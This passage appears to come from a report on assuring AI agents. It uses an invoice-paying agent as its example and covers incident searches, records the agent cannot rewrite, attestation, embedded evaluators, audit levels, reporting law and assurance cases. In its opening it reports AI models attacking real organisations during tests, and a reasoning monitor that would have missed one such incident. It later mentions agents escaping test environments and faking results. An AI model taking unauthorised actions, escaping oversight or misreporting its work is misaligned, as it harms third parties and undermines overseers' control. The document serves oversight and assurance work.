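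In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later corrected this account. The July search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

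The incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The four incidents involved seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. The larger total includes training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models behaved better. A useful rate would count only runs in which internet access was open by mistake.

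The second search is also less conclusive than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time, even if those four were typical. And because a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models, it may have missed the same signs they did.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. The later assessment says Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A company should keep the full records of an incident, since its first explanation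 may be wrong.

On 4 August, AISI reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time in a test that deliberately gave it access.

### Failures that nobody notices or reports

Outcome data can look good because people have stopped checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before merging it.

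| Measure | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes undone per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the total number of changes rose faster, so the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because the review that decides what to merge had become more automated.

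The decline in human review may extend beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. The size of the effect is uncertain. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor.

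The invoice company could make the same mistake with its clerks. If corrections fall from ten a month to two, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may be approving orders without reading them. The company can find out by adding a few orders it knows are wrong to the approval queue and blocking them from reaching the bank.

Complaints can miss some errors, because a supplier who is paid too little will probably complain but one who is paid twice may not. Errors also take time to surface, so if the company compares payments with deliveries at the end of each month, it shouldn't count a payment as correct until that comparison is complete.

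People may also choose not to report incidents. A clerk who expects blame may quietly correct an error, and a supplier of agents may withhold incidents for fear of losing customers. As a result, a supplier that investigates thoroughly can appear worse than one that never investigates. Before comparing two suppliers' incident counts, the company should ask how each one searched, what it searched, and what share of planted failures it found.

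Conditions can also change. Littlewood and Strigini described predictions from past failures as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which works only while future use resembles past use. A summer without incidents is weak evidence about December if the company then takes on fifty new suppliers who send scanned invoices. Forgers may also start targeting the company only after they learn that an agent is making the payments.

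### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

If the agent writes its own log, it can omit or misdescribe an action, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The company should have the kernel and the bank connection send their records directly to a separate machine that the agent cannot access.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a design along these lines from their company, AlphaBitCore. It works roughly as follows for an invoice payment:

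1. The agent proposes a payment.
2. A gateway allows or refuses it and signs the decision.
3. If the gateway allows it, a separate program, which alone holds the bank credential, makes the payment.
4. A recorder signs an entry for each event, including refusals, and puts the hash of the previous entry into each new one.

If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, so a checking program can detect the change as long as the recorder's signing key is safe. An early prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task.

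The chain of hashes protects the entries that have been written, but cannot show that the recorder wrote down everything. Rhodes and Kang assume that recording is complete, and support this assumption by giving only one program the credentials needed to change anything. The company therefore needs to compare the chain with the bank statement every day.

An accurate record can still contain a misleading explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The invoice company's monitor should therefore check payments against orders, deliveries and bank records, and treat the agent's stated reasons only as a clue.

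### Duties to report incidents

The main legal duties to report AI incidents fall on developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so many serious break-ins might not count.

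The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. This duty would not apply to a company merely because its agent paid a forged invoice.

Older laws may apply, depending on what happened. If the agent exposes personal data, for example, a British company normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Financial firms must keep records. Rhodes and Kang note that FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, first addressed supervision and record-keeping for AI agents in its December 2025 report.

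For most incidents, the invoice company will have to rely on its contracts, which should require the agent's supplier and the model provider to report within a fixed time any incident that could affect the company. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, so a three-day limit is realistic. The contracts should also cover near misses, because a forgery that one customer catches may succeed against the next.

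## Third-party attestation: who checks, with what access, and what the signature means

Most of the evidence so far comes from the company that runs the invoice agent, from its supplier, or from people they hired. An insurer or a large customer may want somebody with no stake in the result to confirm that evidence. They usually get a short signed statement and have to work out how much checking the signer did.

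### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of inspection and certification, defines *attestation* as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something has demonstrably met specified requirements. It distinguishes three kinds by who makes the statement:

- In first-party attestation, it is the organisation that provides the product. The kernel's supplier might declare that its kernel enforces the three payment limits.
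- In second-party attestation, it is a user or buyer. The invoice company might send its own engineer to inspect the supplier.
- In third-party attestation, it is a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

The standard calls third-party attestation *accreditation* when it states that an assessor is competent and impartial, and *certification* in all other cases. Remote attestation by hardware is not third-party attestation in this sense.

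An outside firm's penetration test becomes the basis for an attestation only when someone decides from the results that the system met requirements written down beforehand.

### How much checking the statement implies

Accountants issue similar statements about matters other than accounts under an international standard, ISAE 3000, which has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states a positive opinion, such as that the controls worked in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the controls had failed, which can be true because they looked at very little. Neither level corresponds to a number like the 95% confidence level used in statistics.

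What an attestation establishes also depends on the period it covers. Many software suppliers offer their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as those over security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the invoice company requires two people to approve each change to the list of payees, a Type 1 report can confirm that the rule exists and is suitable, but only a Type 2 report covers whether people followed it.

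Even then, the auditor usually checks a sample. Suppose staff changed the list 250 times in a year, and ten of the changes lacked a second approval. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random will miss all ten about 34% of the time.

Both kinds of report assess a process rather than what a product does. Staff could follow the approval rule perfectly and still approve a fraudster's account number. An agent could also pass every test on the day it is tested, even if nobody at the supplier follows a procedure for changing it safely.

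### Two certificates the supplier might show

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating product security. A laboratory checks one version of a product against a document that lists its security functions and the threats they address, and a national body issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI, so a certificate covers the organisation's management system.

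| | Common Criteria certificate for the kernel | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examined | One version, in a stated configuration | Responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and similar arrangements |
| What it tells the invoice agent's owner | A laboratory examined and tested the protections claimed for this version, such as the payee check | The supplier has a procedure for finding and handling risks, and uses it |
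| What it leaves open | Other versions and configurations, and threats the document excludes | Whether any particular product works |
| Usual life | Five years | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits |

Common Criteria has seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. They measure how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product's claims, so a product with weak claims can receive a high level and still offer weak protection. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002, but the requirements behind the certificate assumed that users were not hostile and might at most make casual attempts to get around the security. That assumption would be useless for an agent system, because an attacker may control its model.

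The owner should prefer the product certificate for the three payment limits. The management certificate is more relevant to whether the supplier will handle the next flaw properly. Neither certificate includes an estimate of how often the agent pays a listed supplier the wrong amount.

### Reading an attestation

The owner can learn most of what an attestation is worth by looking for six items. The entries here are invented.

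| Item | Entry | What the owner should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An accredited laboratory, paid by the supplier | Does the accreditation cover this kind of test? |
| Version | Kernel 2.3, with its hash | Is that the hash in our bill of materials? |
| Criteria | The three payment limits | Why is there nothing about duplicate invoices? |
| Access | Source code, proof and a test copy | Who has looked for routes around the kernel on our own server? |
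| Exclusions | The model, the bank connection and the approved list | What other evidence do we have for each? |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the kernel changes | Who will tell us when it lapses? |

METR's reviews of AI developers state their terms and limits near the top. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that their review is relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers can therefore tell that the review checked Anthropic's reasoning and could not have exposed facts missing from the report.

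METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models itself and concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running without anyone's knowledge. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

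An expiry date on a certificate is useful only if someone repeats the check. TRUSTe let websites that met its standards for handling personal data display its seal, and told the public it recertified them every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle. Visitors who saw the seal had no way to tell whether that year's check had been done. The invoice company should ask for the date and report of the latest check, and confirm the certificate with the issuer.

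### What an assessor needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists four things evaluators need, including expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the other two are freedom to publish and sufficient access, including to information about how the models were trained and how their safeguards work.

Access matters because the finished model may be the wrong thing to examine. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so at a much earlier stage of development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model. For example, an assessor who only sends questions to the model cannot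 check whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

Under METR's proposal of 14 October 2026 for assessing developers, the assessor first surveys the record of known misbehaviour, then tests whether that record understates the risk.

For the invoice agent, suppose the record shows 12 wrong payments out of 6,000 in a month. In the first stage, the assessor studies those 12. In the second, the assessor picks 600 of the remaining 5,988 payments at random and compares each with the orders and deliveries. If 3 of them are wrong, there are probably about 30 more the company missed, though with so few found, the true number could plausibly be from 6 to nearly 90. The best estimate of the error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. An assessor who may see only the payments the company has already flagged cannot make this estimate.

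The second stage is much harder with a developer's models, because a model's hidden intention is harder to recognise than a wrong payment. METR has therefore asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data when investigating them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

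Deep access makes the assessor a target for thieves. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An assessor's security is also worth asking about before giving it a bank connection or a proof's source.

It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to do the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that others could verify or falsify, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

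Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers this objection by building each assessment around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to refute. The evaluator then knows what to look for, but the methods are still missing. The invoice company is in a better position than the developers because a competent assessor already knows how to test a claim like "fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000".

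### AVERI's assurance levels

In January 2026 the non-profit AVERI published a detailed plan for auditing the developers of the most capable models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary customers. Most evaluations were one-off and done under private contracts, and the companies kept changing their systems afterwards.

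They propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs, which describe how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly speak about particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for developers of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
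| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. An audit's level reflects how thoroughly the auditor could investigate and how much the company could have misled the auditor. So a developer could pass an AAL-2 audit with worse safeguards than a developer that passed at AAL-1.

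They want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens. All four could happen to the invoice agent:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. The supplier submits its main product, but the invoice company uses a customised version with more permissions.
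- The configuration changes. The auditor tests the agent with a filter for hidden instructions, and somebody later relaxes the filter.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole, as when two copies of the kernel each keep their own daily total.
- Security is strong in one place and weak in another. The connection to the agent is well defended, while anyone in the office can edit the approved list.

The plan's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and so have a stake in the demand for it. That is a reason to want other people's views on how much auditing is worth paying for, but not to reject the plan's account of abstraction errors, which anyone can check against their own system.

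### Who pays, who chooses, who publishes, who is liable

An assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to consider each respect separately.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators.

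Assessors can also have non-financial ties to developers, because people who understand these systems well enough to assess them have often worked for the companies that build them. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would require assessors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

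A supplier that chooses its own assessor can secretly hire one after another until one approves its system. If each assessor passes a faulty system 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a supplier willing to try three will get a faulty system certified 49% of the time. The customer sees a genuine signature but doesn't learn about any refusals. The invoice company can deal with this by choosing the assessor itself or by requiring the supplier to list every assessment it has commissioned.

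If the supplier can block publication of an unfavourable report, readers can infer nothing from the absence of bad reports. Letting the supplier remove confidential details is easier to defend, as long as the assessor may say that details were removed and whether they matter.

Assessors' contracts often cap their liability for errors. A laboratory that risks losing a £20,000 fee has less reason to be careful than one that would have to cover a £100,000 loss from fraud. Customers who rely on the report but didn't commission it may have no claim at all.

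### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, researchers had worried that the laboratories could influence reviews by restricting publication and access.

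On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, desks and access to its internal tools. Infobae describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, those in the middle see more and can publish without approval, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps its embedded team separate from the rest of its staff, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team learns.

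OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor and developer | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Like an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether they were justified |
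| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, within which METR sets its own priorities | Not among the quoted terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with OpenAI's tests of model behaviour and their results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

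The fourth assessor at OpenAI is Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi considers the arrangement closer to contract work.

A third-party report can still depend on the company it examines. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers of Apollo's two reports should therefore distinguish what Apollo established itself from what OpenAI attested to.

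thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

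The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who said the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They have inside knowledge of the company but also a dispute with it. OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord. The pilot was still at an early stage in late November and may yet lead to wider access, since OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow up in early 2027 with more models and more information about release decisions.

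Redactions can limit the detail in a third-party report. In a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates.

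Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders have to take the estimate largely on METR's authority, so the questions about METR's independence matter more than they would if the data were public.

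There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

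Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while METR's access, as Mother Jones points out, depends on company policy.

### Should governments license private assessors?

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, proposes giving assessors a legal role. The government would set standards for outcomes and license *independent verification organisations* to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits. A verification organisation that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023, in which the private regulators could also penalise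 developers.

Supporters argue that governments lack the technical staff and speed to examine these systems, and that competing assessors would keep finding better methods. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, adds that the arrangement would separate technical facts from political decisions.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that licensed AI assessors would face the same pressure as credit rating agencies to do the minimum quickly and cheaply. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst refused the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, as licensed assessors would, but their penalties came many years later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once.

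Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve assessment methods. That doesn't seem to follow, because a regulator could plant known faults in test systems and assign more work to the assessors who find more of them. Assessors would then compete at finding faults and learn the results within weeks. However, this scheme would reward them only for finding the faults somebody thought to plant.

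Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body supervise the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Scholl's examples suggest this may be hard to enforce. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. If only three or four organisations can assess the most capable models, a regulator will hesitate to close one.

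The comparison applies less to the invoice agent. The company that buys the agent loses money when a payment is wrong, so it wants a strict assessor and can insist on one. Buyers of rated loan bundles also lost money, but much of the damage in 2008 fell on people who hadn't bought any. The case for outside control over the choice of assessor is strongest where an AI system's failures would mostly hurt people who never agreed to use it.

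### What the law requires

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For that evaluation, it can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code, so the experts do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

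California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires less. Large developers must disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

Two other Californian bills address the assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers a defence against some lawsuits over certified models. AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it that year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of their misconduct. Audit bills tend to change substantially as they move through a legislature, so developers should check the current text and status of both bills, and of Illinois's SB 315, before relying on any summary.

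Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two companies could both comply with assessments of very different quality.

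None of these measures requires a company that only uses an agent to pay invoices to have the agent audited. If the company's insurer asks for an attestation, the company and the insurer can define in their contract what the accord leaves undefined: who may assess the agent, against which requirements, with what access, and who may read the full report.

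## Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

By now the invoice company has a proof, a bill of materials, a security report, test results, payment records and a laboratory's signature. An insurer who receives all of these still has to work out whether together they justify letting the agent pay people. An *assurance case* sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a *safety case* when it is about safety. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires the argument to be defensible and limits it to a given context.

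### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The top claim is the conclusion the reader is asked to accept. "The agent is safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify which version, which invoices or how much loss it covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual first step as drawing a boundary around the system. Designers miss risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and have to deal with risks they cannot control if it is too big. The approved list belongs inside the invoice agent's boundary because the company's own staff edit it, while the bank's computers belong outside. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider intended use and leave out attacks. The invoice company has to consider attacks because anyone can email it an invoice.

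An assurance case supports its top claim with *subclaims*, evidence for each subclaim, and an argument for why the subclaims are enough to support the top claim. A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt. For example, nine wrong payments among the last 1,000 would rebut the claim that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong, while discovering that the test set contained no scanned invoices would undercut it.

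Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. The two common notations, claims-argument-evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), differ mainly in the names and shapes of their elements.

| Part | In CAE | In GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim, in an ellipse | Goal, in a rectangle | Fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong |
| Argument | Argument, in a rounded box | Strategy, in a parallelogram | The test invoices resemble the real ones, so the test result carries over |
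| Evidence | Evidence, in a rectangle | Solution, in a circle | Results for 4,742 orders |
| Setting | Usually part of the claim's wording | Context, in a rounded box | About 200 payments a day |

Many weak cases jump from a test result to the claim the owner cares about. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, split this into two steps. The *measured claim* is what the evidence directly shows, such as 1 wrong order in 4,742. The *useful claim* is what the owner wants to know, that the agent will get fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 wrong from now on. The step from the measured claim to the useful claim needs its own justification.

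They also recommend checking how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure is

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)],

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. An agent that gets 1 payment in 10,000 wrong would make at most 1 error in 4,742 orders about 92% of the time. An agent that gets 1 in 500 wrong would do so about 0.08% of the time. The result is therefore more than 1,000 times as likely from the good agent. By contrast, a supplier's boast that 500 companies have bought the agent is about as likely either way. The ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the boast is worthless as evidence.

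### The invoice agent's case in full

Suppose the company writes its assurance case on 15 January, after 24 days of shadow running and 30 days in which the agent made 20 payments a day with a clerk approving each one. It now wants to give the agent half the invoices and have clerks check only a random tenth of the payments.

- Top claim: The agent can pay half the company's invoices without a clerk approving each payment, at an acceptable risk.
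  - Setting: Kernel 2.3 and the other versions in the bill of materials. About 100 payments a day, averaging £250. Clerks compare the bank statement with the kernel's record every day.
  - Argument: The owner decided in advance that the risk is acceptable if Claims 1, 2 and 3 are true. Claim 4 is needed because somebody could have falsified or mixed up the evidence for the others.
  - Claim 1: The agent cannot pay an unlisted account, more than £10,000 at once, or more than £100,000 in a day.
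    - Argument: A proved kernel enforces these limits, and the assumptions of the proof hold.
    - Claim 1.1: The specification expresses the limits correctly.
      - Evidence: A reviewed table of feared events, and one run each of a payment that the kernel releases and one that it refuses.
      - Defeater: A negative payment could make room under the daily limit. *Answered:* the code cannot represent a negative amount.
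    - Claim 1.2: The kernel's source meets the specification.
      - Evidence: The formal proof, which current versions of two independent checkers accepted.
    - Claim 1.3: The running kernel comes from that source.
      - Evidence: Signed provenance, an independent rebuild with the same hash, and a hash check at every start.
    - Claim 1.4: Every payment goes through the kernel.
      - Evidence: The security review, the bank's own list of logins, and 30 days of matching bank statements.
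      - Defeater: A leftover bank password and the accounting tool's payment function bypassed the kernel. *Answered:* the company closed both routes, and the reviewers could no longer use them on 20 November.
    - Claim 1.5: The daily total stays correct when two copies of the kernel run together and after a restart.
      - Evidence: Tests of both situations.
    - Claim 1.6: The approved list holds only suppliers' real accounts.
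      - Evidence: A weekly check by the finance director.
      - Defeater: One person can still add an account alone, and a week is long enough to lose £700,000. *Open* until new software arrives later in January.
  - Claim 2: Fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong in normal business.
    - Argument: The agent met the target in tests, the tests resemble the work, and the company would have noticed errors.
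    - Claim 2.1: The agent made at most 1 wrong order in 4,742.
      - Evidence: Orders from shadow running, compared with answers that clerks worked out from purchase orders and deliveries.
    - Claim 2.2: Future invoices will resemble those in the test.
      - Evidence: The test used every invoice as it arrived, and the company recorded the mix of document types.
      - Defeater: Fifty new suppliers start in February. *Answered:* clerks will handle their invoices until the agent has been through a separate test on them.
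    - Claim 2.3: The clerks would have noticed wrong orders.
      - Evidence: They caught all 60 errors that the company planted.
    - Claim 2.4: The agent works as carefully in real use as in a test.
      - Evidence: It made the same decisions with and without a note about testing, and none of its 600 live payments was wrong.
  - Claim 3: A forger who makes 100 attempts gets less than £1,000 on average.
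    - Evidence: Skilled testers made 300 attempts. Of these, 100 aimed at payments that the kernel allows, and none succeeded.
    - Defeater: One hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 3% per attempt, and the claim needs about 0.01%. *Open.*
  - Claim 4: The evidence is genuine and concerns these versions.
    - Evidence: An accredited laboratory's signed report on kernel 2.3, with the same hash as in the bill of materials, and records on a machine that the agent cannot reach.
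    - Defeater: The laboratory did not examine the model, the bank connection or the approved list. *Partly answered:* the security reviewers covered the bank connection and the list. For the model, the company relies on its own tests.

Two defeaters in the outline are still open, so the case does not yet support the top claim. Without the outline, a reader could find all six of the company's reports favourable.

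### How proof and measurement divide the work

At the owner's target rate, ordinary errors cost about £50 on a full day's payments. Under the proved limit, the company could lose up to £100,000 in a day, or £200,000 if nobody discovers a fraud until the end of the second day. The company needs both numbers because the tests cannot rule out a disastrous day and the proof gives no estimate of ordinary errors.

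Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Suppose an assessor has a doubt *x* that the failure rate is below *y*. The most cautious assumption is that if the claim is false, every payment fails. The chance that the next payment is wrong is then at most

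*x* + (1 − *x*)*y*.

With a doubt of 10% and a rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 10.1%, a hundred times the owner's target. The company can't afford enough testing to make *x* negligible, but it can limit the resulting loss. If the kernel's limits hold and clerks discover the trouble within a day, the company faces a 10% chance of losing £100,000. That is an expected loss of £10,000, which the owner can compare with the savings from using the agent.

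For Claim 3, a tighter proved limit can also replace a lot of testing, as in the failure budget for forgery. The same calculation gives the number of clean test attempts needed at lower limits.

| Most that a successful forger can take | Clean, independent attempts needed |
|---|---|
| £100,000 | About 29,800 |
| £10,000 | About 2,840 |
| £5,000 | About 1,340 |
| £2,000 | About 430 |
| £1,000 | None |

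The claim in the last row holds even if every forgery succeeds, but £1,000 a day covers only about four ordinary payments.

### Adding doubts and multiplying them

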